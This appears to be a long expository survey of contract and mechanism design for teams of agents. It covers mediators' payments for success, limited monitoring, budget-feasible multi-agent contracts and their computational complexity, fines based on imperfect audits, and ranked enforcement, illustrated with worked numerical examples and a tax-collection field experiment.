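A narrower version of the problem arises in the two-agent project, where effort is all or nothing. If success is worth V to the team, joint effort raises total payoffs when V is above 0.2. But each agent needs a stake of 0.12 in success, so sharing the output can motivate both agents only when V is at least 0.24. At a value of 0.22, for example, joint effort is worthwhile, but no division of the output supports it.

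An outside party could fix this without losing money on average. It would add 0.004 after each success and collect 0.016 after each failure. Each agent would get 0.112 on success and pay 0.008 on failure, a difference of 0.12.

### Deviations that outcomes cannot reveal

A mediator that sees only outcomes cannot steer agents to some targets, however much it can spend. An agent's expected payment is the average of the payments for each outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. So if two combinations of actions give the same outcome probabilities, any payment schedule pays each agent the same amount on average for both.

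Suppose each agent in the project can also work carelessly, at a cost of 0.05 instead of 0.06. The chance of success is the same, but the agent exposes customers' private data, and the mediator does not discover this. Careless work saves the agent 0.01 under every possible payment schedule, so a larger payment gives it more reason to work but no reason to work carefully.

The deviation need not be a single action. Suppose an agent can choose among three levels of effort:

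| Effort | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Choosing between no effort and high effort by coin toss also gives a 50% chance of success, at an average cost of 0.03. The mediator therefore cannot get medium effort, because it would have to promise at least 0.167 to make medium effort better than none, and at most 0.033 to stop the agent from preferring high effort.

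A mediator with its own money only has to detect deviations. In the two-agent project, the chance of success is 0.3 whichever agent shirks, so the outcome doesn't show which one did. Payments on success still work because both agents lose their payment when the project fails. A team that has to balance its budget also needs outcomes that help distinguish one agent's deviation from another's, because any money it takes from one member must go to another. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin set out conditions of this kind in their 1994 work on repeated games.

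Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, show that a team with a mediator does not always have to identify the culprit. For each profitable deviation, there must be some way for the group to behave that makes somebody statistically identifiable as innocent. The mediator can vary its private recommendations so that different behaviour exposes different deviations. An earlier version, Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, describes one use of this idea as appointing a "secret principal".

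For example, in the project with a success value of 0.22, the mediator tells both agents to work in 90% of rounds, and they split the value of any success in those rounds equally. In the other 10%, it tells one agent, chosen at random, to rest and the other to work. An agent told to work does not know whether the other agent is working or resting.

When agent 2 is resting, agent 1 can lower the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2 by shirking. If agent 2 disobeyed, it could only raise the chance, so it can't be responsible for a fall. Agent 1's incentive can therefore safely come from payments between the two agents, which leave agent 1 better off by 1.5 after a success in such a round than after a failure.

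In 100 rounds, agent 1 expects to hear "work" 95 times, including about 5 when agent 2 is resting. Shirking in all 95 would save it 95 × 0.06 = 5.70. It would lose 90 × 0.5 × 0.11 = 4.95 in the ordinary rounds and 5 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75 in the others, for a total of 5.70, the same as the saving. A slightly larger stake would make working the better choice. A resting agent does not want to work secretly, because success now costs it money.

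The team needs no outside money, and its average payoff is 0.051 per round, compared with 0.044 if nobody works and 0.056 if both agents always work. The mediator can get closer to 0.056 by using fewer rest rounds, but the required stake grows. If only 1% of rounds include a resting agent, the stake has to be 10.5, almost 50 times the value of a success. The agents would have to be able to afford that stake, and they could still end up in an equilibrium in which both ignore the advice to work.

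### What better signals buy

Suppose the mediator in the original example can also run a check on agent 1. The check comes out positive 90% of the time if agent 1 worked and 10% of the time if it shirked. Paying agent 1 0.06/0.8 = 0.075 for a positive result makes working worthwhile for it, whatever agent 2 does. The expected payment is 0.0675. Agent 2 can then rely on agent 1 to work, so a payment of 0.12 on success, or 0.096 on average, is enough to make agent 2 work too. The total expected payment is 0.1635 instead of 0.576, and joint effort is still the only equilibrium.

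A similar check on agent 2 would only reduce the total to 0.135. The first check is therefore worth about 0.41 per play to the mediator and the second about 0.03. Most of the value comes from giving one agent a reason to work that doesn't depend on the other agent.

#### Dividing a group into monitoring teams

Halac and colleagues study how to spread limited monitoring over a larger group. Each agent completes its task with probability p₁ if it works and p₀ if it shirks. The principal divides the agents into monitoring teams and learns, for each team, only whether all its members completed their tasks.

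If joint effort only has to be an equilibrium, the division makes no difference. An agent's expected payment depends on the chance of a good signal without its effort divided by the chance with it. When its teammates work, that ratio is p₀/p₁ in a team of any size. Halac and colleagues suggest this is why earlier theorists found so little value in monitoring individuals.

The result changes when joint effort has to be the only equilibrium. An agent that must work even if some teammates shirk needs a bonus p₁/p₀ times larger for each of those teammates. With four agents, an effort cost of 0.06, p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.4, the expected costs are:

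| Monitoring teams | Joint effort is an equilibrium | Joint effort is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One team of four | 0.48 | 1.80 |
| Three agents and one | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Two pairs | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| One pair and two single agents | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Four single agents | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Splitting the group into two pairs saves 1.08, and each further split saves only 0.12. Halac and colleagues prove that the principal should always use all its monitoring capacity and make the teams as equal in size as possible. Monitoring each of the four agents separately still costs twice the 0.24 that a mediator would pay if it saw their actions, because an agent that shirks still completes its task 40% of the time.

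If effort costs differ, the principal should put the agents with the lowest costs in different teams. With costs of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the bonuses total 0.56 if the two lowest-cost agents are paired with each other, and 0.52 if each is paired with a higher-cost agent. In each of these mixed pairs, the lower-cost agent gets the bonus that makes working its dominant strategy, and the higher-cost agent can rely on it to work.

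Often the principal can't group agents freely. In hiring, for instance, it can judge the pool of applicants separately from the final hires, but it can't judge the advertising and the job offers together without the interviews that come between them. When agents work in such a sequence, Halac and colleagues find that the principal tends to put those with higher costs in smaller teams. It monitors them closely and pays them little more than their costs, while it monitors agents with lower costs less and pays them further above their costs.

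#### Comparing agents that share the same luck

Other agents' results can also be informative. Holmstrom showed which signals make monitoring valuable and applied this to relative performance evaluation, where an agent's pay depends on how others did. Suppose half of all days are easy and an agent's task succeeds whatever it does. On hard days, the task succeeds 60% of the time if the agent works and never if it shirks. Working costs the agent 0.06 and raises its overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so the mediator has to pay 0.2 per success, or 0.16 on average, to get it to work.

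If the failures of other agents reveal which days are hard, the mediator can pay for success only on those days. The payment is still 0.2, but the mediator makes it 30% of the time instead of 80%, so the average payment drops to 0.06, which equals the cost of the effort. The mediator saves this money without seeing what the agent did, because it no longer pays for successes that are not evidence of effort.

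#### Looking at work halfway through

A mediator may also see how a project is going before it ends. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, study a single agent that acts, reaches an intermediate state and then acts again. The principal sees the intermediate state and the final outcome, but neither action. It can pay the agent for reaching a particular state, or end the project if it doesn't like that state.

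In one example, a student who prepares for a mid-term presentation, at a cost of 1.8, passes it with probability 0.9, and a student who doesn't prepare always fails. After a pass, the student's final program always works. After a fail, it works 10% of the time, or 80% if the student makes a late effort that costs 2. A teacher who pays only for a working program has to promise about 2.22 to get the student to prepare, and pays 2.02 on average. Paying 2 for a pass instead costs the teacher 1.80 on average, which is exactly the cost of preparation, because only a student who prepared can pass.

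Zhang and Fang prove that halfway payments help only if the state reveals something about the agent's first action, not just whether the agent has been lucky so far. Ending the project can help even when the state shows only luck, because the principal avoids paying for work with poor prospects. Neither method helps if the final outcome already shows which state the project passed through.

The threat to end a project can also prevent early shirking. In another of their examples, success is worth 10 to an employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and leads 99% of the time to a good state, from which success is certain. A worker that shirks reaches a bad state, from which a late effort costing 4 succeeds 60% of the time.

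If the employer pays only for success, it would have to promise about 10.20 to make the worker start early, which is more than success is worth. Its best option is to promise 8 and accept the late effort, for a profit of 1.2. If it can commit to ending the project in the bad state, a promise of 8.08 is enough to make the worker start early, and its profit rises to 1.9. But this commitment is hard to keep, because once the project is in the bad state, the employer would gain about 1.15 by letting the worker continue. A worker that expects this will shirk at the start.

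The mediator can learn more without telling the agents more. Tian (2026) finds in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* that better monitoring lets a designer do more, but that fully disclosing the results is not always best. For example, an agent working for a success payment has little reason to continue once it learns that the project will almost certainly fail.

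## Choosing whom to pay when actions are hidden and money is short

A mediator with a fixed budget often can't afford to motivate every agent that could help, so it has to choose a team. This is hard if it sees only whether the project succeeded, because the payment each agent needs depends on who else is working. The mediator can still find a reasonably good team quickly if the agents' contributions overlap and each agent only decides whether to work, but giving even one agent another option can make a quick solution impossible.

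### A budget for payments on success

Feldman and colleagues define the problem in *Budget-Feasible Contracts*. Each of n agents either works or does nothing, and agent i's cost of working is cᵢ. If the agents in a group S work, the project succeeds with probability f(S), and success is worth 1 to the mediator.

Applied to each member, the earlier formula for payments on success gives the total that the team needs:

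p(S) = the sum over all i in S of cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)]

The amount in brackets is agent i's contribution. The mediator owes all of p(S) whenever the project succeeds, so it must hold that much in reserve, and a budget of B allows only teams with p(S) ≤ B.

Small contributions use up a lot of this budget. Suppose one agent can raise the chance of success by 0.4 at a cost of 0.04. It needs a payment of 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If four agents share the job, each adding 0.1 at a cost of 0.01, each also needs 0.1, so the team needs 0.4. A mediator that saw actions would pay 0.04 in total in both cases. When actions are hidden, it therefore takes less money to pay a few agents with large contributions than many with small ones.

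### How contributions combine

The results depend on the shape of f. f is additive if the amount each agent adds doesn't depend on who else works, as when three agents test separate parts of a program and each adds 0.2.

A submodular function has diminishing returns, so an agent's contribution never grows when more of the others work. Suppose the project succeeds if anyone finds a certain bug, and each agent that works finds it half the time. The probability of success is 0.5 with one agent working, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three. If effort costs 0.05, one agent needs a payment of 0.1 if the project succeeds. Two agents need 0.2 each, because each adds only 0.25 to the probability, and three need 0.4 each. The totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, so a budget of 1 is too small for three agents.

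XOS functions are more general. The agents can follow any of several additive plans, and f is the success probability of the best plan for the agents who work. For example, under plan A, agents 1 and 2 add 0.4 each and agent 3 adds 0.2. Under plan B, agent 3 adds 0.4 and the others add nothing. If only agent 3 is working, agent 1 adds 0.2 by joining, since the success probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if agents 2 and 3 are both working, agent 1 adds 0.4. An agent's contribution can therefore grow as others join, which submodular functions rule out.

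Every additive function is submodular, and every submodular function is XOS. None of these classes includes projects with strong complementarities, like the earlier one in which the first worker added 0.1 to the chance of success and the second added 0.5.

### What a smaller budget costs

The price of frugality is the largest possible ratio between the best result under a budget B and the best result under a smaller budget b. Feldman and colleagues assume that b is still enough to pay any single agent working alone, because otherwise the mediator might be unable to motivate anyone. They prove that for XOS functions this ratio is of order min(B/b, n). Cutting the budget by a factor of ten therefore reduces the best result by at most a factor of ten, up to a constant.

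For submodular functions, they find the exact price when the goal is either the chance of success or welfare, which here means the chance of success minus the cost of effort. It is

min(⌈2B/b⌉ − 1, n)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, suppose four agents each add 0.25 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.0625, so that each needs a payment of 0.25. A budget of 1 pays for all four and makes success certain. A budget of 0.4 pays for only one, because two would need 0.5. The chance of success falls by a factor of 4 although the budget fell by a factor of only 2.5, and the mediator can't use the remaining 0.15. The worst cases are all of this kind, with identical agents who are each slightly too expensive for the mediator to afford two:

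| Budget falls from 1 to | Largest loss factor | A team that suffers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 agents needing 0.5 each |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 agents needing 0.333 each |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 agents needing 0.25 each |
| 0.1 | 19 | 19 agents needing 0.053 each |

In the four-agent example, a mediator that wants profit (the value of success minus the payments) loses less. Even with a budget of 1, it would motivate only two agents, for a profit of 0.25, and with a budget of 0.4 it still makes 0.1875. Feldman and colleagues prove that the largest factor by which this cut in the budget can reduce profit is between 1.6 and 4, and conjecture that it is 1.6.

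With XOS functions, a tiny budget cut can reduce the chance of success by more than half. Suppose that in the example with two plans, effort costs 0.2 each for agents 1 and 2 and nothing for agent 3. The full team requires payments of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and always succeeds. Every pair also requires payments of 1, so a budget of 0.99 covers only one agent, and the chance of success falls to 0.4.

The loss can grow with the size of the group if f is merely subadditive, which means that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately. In Feldman and colleagues' example with 100 agents, a budget of 1 pays for 51 of them and gives a 70% chance of success. The project crosses a threshold only if all 51 work, so each adds a lot to the chance of success and needs little pay. A budget of 0.99 is too small to reach the threshold. Below it, each agent adds little and needs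 about ten times as much pay, so the mediator can afford only five agents, who give a 15% chance of success.

### Shrinking a team to fit the budget

The upper limits on the price of frugality come from a method for cutting down a team that is too expensive. Suppose f is submodular, a team needs payments of 1 and the mediator has 0.5. The method divides the team into three groups. Each agent that needs more than 0.25 forms its own group. The method then forms groups from the remaining agents, adding them one at a time until the group's payments exceed 0.25. The leftover agents form the last group.

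If ten agents need 0.1 each, the groups have three, three and four members and need 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. In general, each of the first two groups needs at most 0.5, because it needs at most 0.25 before its last agent is added, and that agent needs at most 0.25. The leftover group also needs at most 0.5, because the other two have already taken more than 0.25 each. An expensive agent is affordable by assumption.

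With diminishing returns, the three groups' separate chances of success add up to at least the full team's chance. At least one group therefore has a third or more of the full team's chance, and the mediator keeps that group. Each of its members adds at least as much to the chance of success as they did in the full team, so the payments they need don't rise.

With XOS functions, an agent's contribution can fall when others leave. The method then also removes agents whose contributions have fallen by more than half. Feldman and colleagues prove that these removals lower the group's chance of success by at most half.

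### Profit, welfare and success

A team that is excellent for one goal can be useless for another. For example, an agent that guarantees success but needs a payment of 1 maximises the chance of success and leaves the mediator with no profit. Feldman and colleagues nevertheless prove that a fast method for finding nearly the best team for profit, welfare or success can be turned into a fast method for either of the other two goals, losing at most a constant factor in quality.

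For any team, profit is at most welfare, and welfare is at most the chance of success. An agent is light if it needs a payment of at most 0.5 when it works alone. The team of light agents with the highest chance of success within the budget can be shrunk until it needs at most two thirds of the original payments. If f is submodular, the smaller team keeps at least half the chance of success, and the mediator keeps at least a third of the value. Profit is then at least a sixth of the original chance of success, so the smaller team is within a factor of six of the best light team for all three goals. No budget of 1 or less can pay for two agents that are not light, so it is enough to compare this team with each agent on its own.

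The size of the budget doesn't matter much either. Multiplying all costs by five multiplies all payments by five, so finding the most successful team for a budget of 0.2 is the same problem as finding it for a budget of 1 with costs five times as high.

These conversions let a mediator use existing profit-maximising algorithms designed for problems without a separate budget. For submodular functions, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) improved the guarantee from 1/258 of the best profit to 1/3.287, or about 30%. But converting this algorithm to handle an arbitrary goal and budget reduces the guarantee to about 1/119 of the best result. The theory therefore shows that the problem is manageable in principle, but it does not guarantee good results in practice.

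With 15 agents, a computer can check all 32,768 teams, but with 30 there are more than a billion, and the mediator has to learn about f through a limited number of questions. If f is submodular, the mediator only needs to ask for the chance of success of particular teams. If f is XOS, it also has to ask a harder question: given a price for each agent, which team has the highest chance of success minus its total price?

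The problem is easier for additive functions. If the goal is success or welfare, choosing a team is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Finding the exact best choice is NP-hard, but fast algorithms can get as close to it as desired. The same is true for profit.

The mediator may also have to decide before it has seen all the candidates. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026), agents arrive one at a time. Under one of its algorithms, the mediator promises each agent it hires twice the payment needed at that moment, with a cap of 0.5 on the total. The payment is doubled because later arrivals can make earlier agents' contributions smaller. Some hired agents may still shirk, but those that work achieve at least half of what the whole team would have. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a budget that shrinks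 only when the mediator actually pays, so the money left for later agents depends on earlier results. In a case with three possible outcomes, it guarantees about 43% of the best achievable value.

### One more action

Real agents can usually do more than work or shirk. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent choose any combination of several actions. It proves that with a submodular f and a budget below 1, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, however small. This holds for profit, welfare and success, even if all agents but one can only work or shirk and the other has one extra action. Randomised algorithms also fail, except with a tiny probability. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

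In one version of the construction, the budget is 0.5 and there are 40 ordinary agents, each of whom can add 0.001 to the chance of success through effort that costs almost nothing. A special agent has a good action, which costs just under 0.25 and adds 0.5, and a bad action, which costs 0.00075 and normally adds 0.002. If the special agent gets nearly the whole budget, the good action earns it 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25, or about nothing, while the bad action earns it about 0.5 × 0.002 − 0.00075 = 0.00025, so it prefers the bad action.

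The one exception is when a particular 20 of the ordinary agents work and nobody else does. The bad action then adds only 0.0015 and is no longer profitable. The mediator can just afford to pay these 20 agents as well, and the project then succeeds 52% of the time. Every other affordable contract gives at most 2.2%, and shrinking the small numbers in the proof can make this gap arbitrarily large.

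The mediator therefore has to find the right 20 agents among about 138 billion possible groups. Asking about a wrong group tells the mediator only that the group is wrong.

The example depends on the exact budget, though. With a budget of 0.501, the mediator could pay the special agent enough to make the good action its best choice without any help from the others. The theorem covers every budget below 1, but it uses a project designed specifically for each budget. A mediator whose limit is slightly flexible may rarely meet such a case.

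Removing any one of the three ingredients (the budget, the extra action or the general submodular function) restores a constant-factor guarantee. For the third, it is enough to restrict f to functions that satisfy a condition called gross substitutes. Under this condition, if some prices rise, a buyer who had chosen the best set of actions never needs to drop one whose price stayed the same. This guarantees that an agent willing to take an action alongside the others is still willing to take it when some of them stop working. The special agent violates this condition, because it takes the good action only if the right 20 agents work.

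The table shows how close fast algorithms can come to the best profit:

| Success function | Work or shirk, with a budget | Several actions, no separate budget | Several actions, with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | As close as desired | As close as desired | As close as desired |
| Gross substitutes | Within a constant factor | Within a constant factor | Within a constant factor |
| Submodular | Within a constant factor | Within a constant factor | No guarantee |

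A constant-factor guarantee cannot always be improved. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) proves that with several actions per agent, reaching 70% of the best profit is NP-hard even for a simple kind of gross-substitutes function. Complementary actions, which reinforce each other, make the problem harder even without a separate budget. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proves that when agents have several such actions each, two agents are enough to rule out any guarantee, unless P = NP.

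### Several payers and a broker

The budget may come from several parties that would all benefit from the project, such as firms that share a platform. *BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, 2026) studies a broker that asks each payer what success is worth to it, collects money from the payers and pays the agents, who can work or shirk. All payments are made only if the project succeeds, and the broker can exclude a payer from the benefits. The broker aims to maximize the included payers' total expected value while making it best for each payer to report its value honestly.

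If the broker can run a deficit, it can get within a constant factor of what it could achieve by spending the payers' whole combined value on the agents, but the deficit can be large. Suppose two payers each value success at 1, and a single agent guarantees success at a cost of 1. The broker hires the agent whenever the reported values add up to at least 1. Either payer could report zero without changing the decision, so an honest scheme can't charge either of them, and the broker loses the full 1 it pays the agent.

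If the broker has to balance its budget, no deterministic scheme can guarantee any fraction of this benchmark, even with a single payer. Suppose agent 1 adds 0.1 to the chance of success and needs a payment of 0.1, while agent 2 adds 0.9 and needs 1. If the payer's value is 0.1, the broker can hire only agent 1 and has to charge the payer 0.1. If the value is 1, the broker should hire agent 2, but then it has to charge 1 and the payer gains nothing. By reporting a value of 0.1 instead, the payer gains (1 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.09.

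To keep the payer honest, the broker must either hire nobody when the value is low or settle for agent 1 when it is high. Settling for agent 1 reduces the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, and more extreme numbers can make the loss arbitrarily large. Randomised schemes do better, but their worst-case loss still grows at least in proportion to the number of agents.

Shi and colleagues get a better guarantee by comparing the broker with a weaker benchmark. The benchmark's budget is a quarter of the most the broker could raise by charging a single price that at least two payers would accept. If the payers' values are 10, 6 and 5, the best such price is 5, which raises 15, so the benchmark's budget is 3.75 instead of 21, the sum of the values. Their scheme randomly splits the payers into two groups and uses one group's reports to decide how much the other must raise. Its loss against this benchmark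 grows only with the logarithm of the number of payers and doesn't depend on the number of agents.

### When the agents might choose another equilibrium

Most of these guarantees depend on the optimistic assumption that the agents will find the good equilibrium if there are several. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the agents coordinate on the equilibrium best for the payers.

This is a minor weakness if f is submodular, agents can only work or shirk, and effort always costs something. An agent's work then adds at least as much when some teammates shirk as when they all work, so a payment slightly above the minimum makes working its best choice whatever they do. The mediator needs only a little spare money to offer this. Feldman and colleagues give an example with none to spare, in which an agent's effort costs 0.5 and guarantees success, and the budget is exactly 0.5. The mediator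 can make the agent indifferent between working and shirking but can't break the tie, so shirking is also an equilibrium.

The problem is more serious for XOS functions. In the example with two plans, payments of 0.5 each to agents 1 and 2 support an equilibrium in which everyone works and the project always succeeds. But agent 3 working alone, with a 0.4 chance of success, is also an equilibrium. By joining, agent 1 would raise that chance by only 0.2, which earns it 0.1 at a cost of 0.2, and the same is true of agent 2. To rule out this second equilibrium, the mediator would have to raise one of the two payments to just over 1. The total would then exceed 1.5, which is more than success is worth.

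When agents have several actions and f is submodular, the mediator can guard against bad equilibria by paying more. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) shows that if the mediator doubles the payments that support a plan and adds a tiny amount, every equilibrium has at least half the plan's chance of success. The paper uses this result to find contracts without a separate budget that give a constant fraction of the best profit in every equilibrium. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to the long-run behaviour of no-regret learners. A mediator with a hard budget can use this protection only if the plan's original payments take less than half of the budget.

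## Penalties, audits and shared incentive funds

A mediator that can fine agents as well as pay them needs much less money. If it sees every action and can set fines as high as it likes, it can enforce any outcome without spending or collecting anything. But real agents have limited assets and can often leave, while inspections cost money and sometimes lead the mediator to accuse the wrong agent. Each of these problems brings back some of the costs that fines would otherwise remove.

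### Any outcome for nothing

Suppose the mediator can fine agents, which Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out, and suppose it sees every action and no agent can leave the game. The mediator picks an action for each agent and announces a fine for doing anything else. If the fine is larger than the most an agent could gain by deviating, whatever the others do, complying is a dominant strategy, so every agent complies and the mediator never levies the fine.

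In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can replace rewards costing 4 per play with a fine slightly above 2. Both have to offset the same gain from defecting, but the mediator must pay the rewards every time the players comply, and collects the fine only when they don't.

The target outcome does not have to be an equilibrium or good for anyone. In the provider game, a fine slightly above 4 for using the fast provider makes both agents use the slow one. They get 2 each, the worst outcome in the game. A mediator that could only pay would have to spend 8 to get the same result.

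Fines also require a different kind of trust, because agents have to believe that the mediator will not fine those that complied. A mediator that keeps the money from fines has a reason to fine them anyway.

### Limited assets and the freedom to leave

Suppose the mediator can take at most L from an agent that deviates from the target. If the agent would gain g by deviating, the threat of losing L offsets part of that gain, and the mediator has to cover the remaining g − L with a reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 2 by defecting, so with L = 0.5 the price of mutual cooperation is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The price falls to zero once L reaches 2.

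If an agent can leave the game, the mediator must also pay it enough to stay. If the agent gets u at the target and would get o elsewhere, that payment is at least o − u. The least the mediator can pay the agent is therefore the largest of 0, g − L and o − u.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma would get 1 by leaving. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 3, so they stay, and the mediator can still use large fines to enforce cooperation without paying anything. But if the mediator wants player 1 to cooperate while player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 and will leave unless the mediator pays it 1. Freedom to leave protects agents from bad targets, and it costs the mediator nothing if the target is better for every agent than leaving.

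Leaving after a deviation is a bigger problem, because a player that takes 5 by defecting and then disappears pays no fine. The owner of an AI agent might close its account and open another under a new name, in which case L is only what the mediator already holds. The mediator could demand a deposit, but this would keep out owners who can't afford to tie up the money.

### Fines based on unreliable evidence

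Now suppose the mediator sees only a report on each agent. The report accuses an agent that deviated with probability d, the detection rate, and an agent that complied with probability a, the false-alarm rate. The mediator charges F after every accusation. Complying then costs the agent aF on average, while deviating gains it g and costs dF. The agent complies if g − dF is at most −aF, which means

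F ≥ g / (d − a)

With g = 7, d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, the fine has to be at least 10. At exactly 10, a compliant agent loses 1 on average. A deviating agent gains 7 and loses 8 on average, so it also ends up 1 worse off. A slightly larger fine makes complying the better choice. The mediator now collects fines, and if the scheme works, they all come from compliant agents.

False alarms quickly make fines more expensive for compliant agents. With the same gain and detection rate:

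| False-alarm rate | Fine needed | Average loss of a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 11.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 17.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.6 | 35.00 | 21.00 |

If the false-alarm rate equals the detection rate, no fine works, because the report says nothing about what the agent did.

An agent that is free to leave will leave if these losses exceed what staying is worth to it. The mediator can prevent this by paying every agent 1 per round regardless of its report. These payments don't affect the choice between complying and deviating, and the fines cover them on average.

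A reward of 10 for a clean report would create the same incentive as a fine of 10 for an accusation. But compliant agents get clean reports 90% of the time, so the mediator would pay each of them 9 on average instead of collecting 1. The mediator can also combine a fine with a reward, as long as they add up to 10. If agents can pay at most 4, it sets a fine of 4 and a reward of 6, and pays each compliant agent 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5 on average. Each extra unit it can take from an accused agent saves it one unit per agent per round.

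Better evidence also reduces compliant agents' losses. Suppose the mediator rechecks every accused agent and levies the fine only if the second check agrees. If the errors are independent, the detection rate falls to 0.64 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. The fine rises to 11.11, but a compliant agent's average loss drops from 1 to 0.11. Only one compliant agent in ten needs the second check. The gain would be much smaller if both checks used the same software and made the same mistakes.

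### Rare inspections and large fines

A mediator that pays for each inspection may want to inspect only a share s of the agents, chosen at random. Both rates are then multiplied by s, so the fine has to be g/[s(d − a)]. In the example, inspecting one agent in ten requires a fine of 100. The average loss from false alarms is still 1, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing 100.

In theory, the mediator can save almost all the cost of inspection by setting a large enough fine, an idea economists associate with Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, explain why governments can't rely on it. The US tax authority audits fewer than 1% of returns each year, so even if audits were perfect, deterring a taxpayer who cared only about money would require a charge of about 100 times the unpaid tax. The actual penalty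 for negligent underreporting is 20%, and the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution limits excessive punishment.

Very large fines can also make violations worse. *The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade* cites George Stigler's argument that penalties should give offenders a reason to choose the less harmful offence. If the state executes people for minor offences as well as for murder, a minor offender faces no extra penalty for killing someone. Similarly, if a platform bans agents for every violation, the penalty gives them no reason to choose a minor violation over a serious one.

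### Punishing in a known order

When the mediator can't raise its fines or its capacity, it can still choose how to use that capacity. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed this problem in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman's own summary, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them 10, the penalty for violating it is 15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose 7.50:

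| | Bob complies | Bob violates |
|---|---|---|
| Al complies | −10, −10 | −10, −15 |
| Al violates | −15, −10 | −7.50, −7.50 |

Each wants to do what the other does. If Al chooses first, he knows that Bob will copy him, so he violates and Bob does too. Every round has two violations and one punishment. If the authorities could punish both, neither would violate, so there would be no punishments.

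The authorities can achieve the same result without extra capacity by announcing that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al then complies. Bob knows this, so he is certain he will be punished if he violates, and he complies too.

The advantage of a known order grows with the number of agents. Suppose 300 agents face the same costs. If the mediator chooses at random whom to punish, it must be able to punish 200 of them to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone violates, because the expected penalty is then 15 × 200/300 = 10, and any smaller capacity would leave it below 10. If the order is known, being able to punish one agent is enough in theory, because the first agent complies, the second then becomes first in line, and so on.

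Bond and Hagerty's *Preventing crime waves* (2009) also finds that several equilibria arise naturally when enforcers must fix their resources in advance. The known order removes the bad equilibrium the same way Winter's unequal bonuses do for teams. But it treats agents unequally only if they violate the rule, which Chassang and colleagues consider much easier to justify than paying or charging compliant agents different amounts.

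Ranking only works if the mediator can see who complied without using up its capacity. A tax office, for example, knows who has paid, and its scarce resource is the staff to pursue those who haven't. If the mediator had to inspect agents to check compliance, its single inspection would always go to the first agent in line, and the second could violate safely. For AI agents, ranking seems most useful when violations are easy to detect from logs but following up on them takes a lot of resources.

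Collusion is another weakness. If Al and Bob both comply, they lose 20 together, but if both violate, only Al is punished and they lose 15. Bob can pay Al 7 to violate, which leaves Al with a loss of 8 and Bob with a loss of 7. If one owner has 300 agents, they lose 3,000 in total by complying, so the mediator again needs to be able to punish 200 of them.

### Ranked enforcement in practice

Some agents can't comply. Chassang and colleagues prove that if a share q of a large population is unable to comply, a mediator that can audit a share α can enforce the rule on only the first α/q of the line. For example, if 10% can't comply and the mediator can audit 5%, the agents in the first half of the line who can comply will do so. Auditing the agents in that half who can't comply uses up the mediator's capacity. Wrongly pursuing a compliant agent would also use up capacity. The mediator should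 therefore put agents near the front if they owe a lot and are likely to be able to pay.

Chassang and colleagues tested this online with 800 people in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points and could settle for between 80 and 92, with lower prices for settling earlier. Two players in each group were unable to settle, and there were two audits, so in theory ranking should have persuaded everyone else to settle. These were the results among players who could:

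| Enforcement | Share that settled |
|---|---|
| Random audits | 47.7% |
| Known order | 54.4% |
| Known order, and players see how many have settled | 59.6% |
| Known order, and players also see their current place in line | 66.6% |

Ranking helped, but a third of the players still didn't settle under the best version. Many probably did not work through the chain of reasoning about everyone ahead of them. Showing players their current place in line makes most of that reasoning unnecessary, since a player who is first or second can see that an audit is certain.

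Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, then tried ranking on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes in a district of Lima, Peru. The city could order banks to seize money from about 400 accounts per month. In the ranked group, it gave the 400 people at the top of the list a deadline of about six weeks, and moved others up as people paid. In the comparison group, it sent warnings to most people at once.

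Over five months, the city collected 9.2% more from the ranked group than from the other group, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It seized money 533 times in the ranked group and 531 times in the other, so the improvement came from using the same capacity differently. It also sent far fewer notices and legal warnings to the ranked group.

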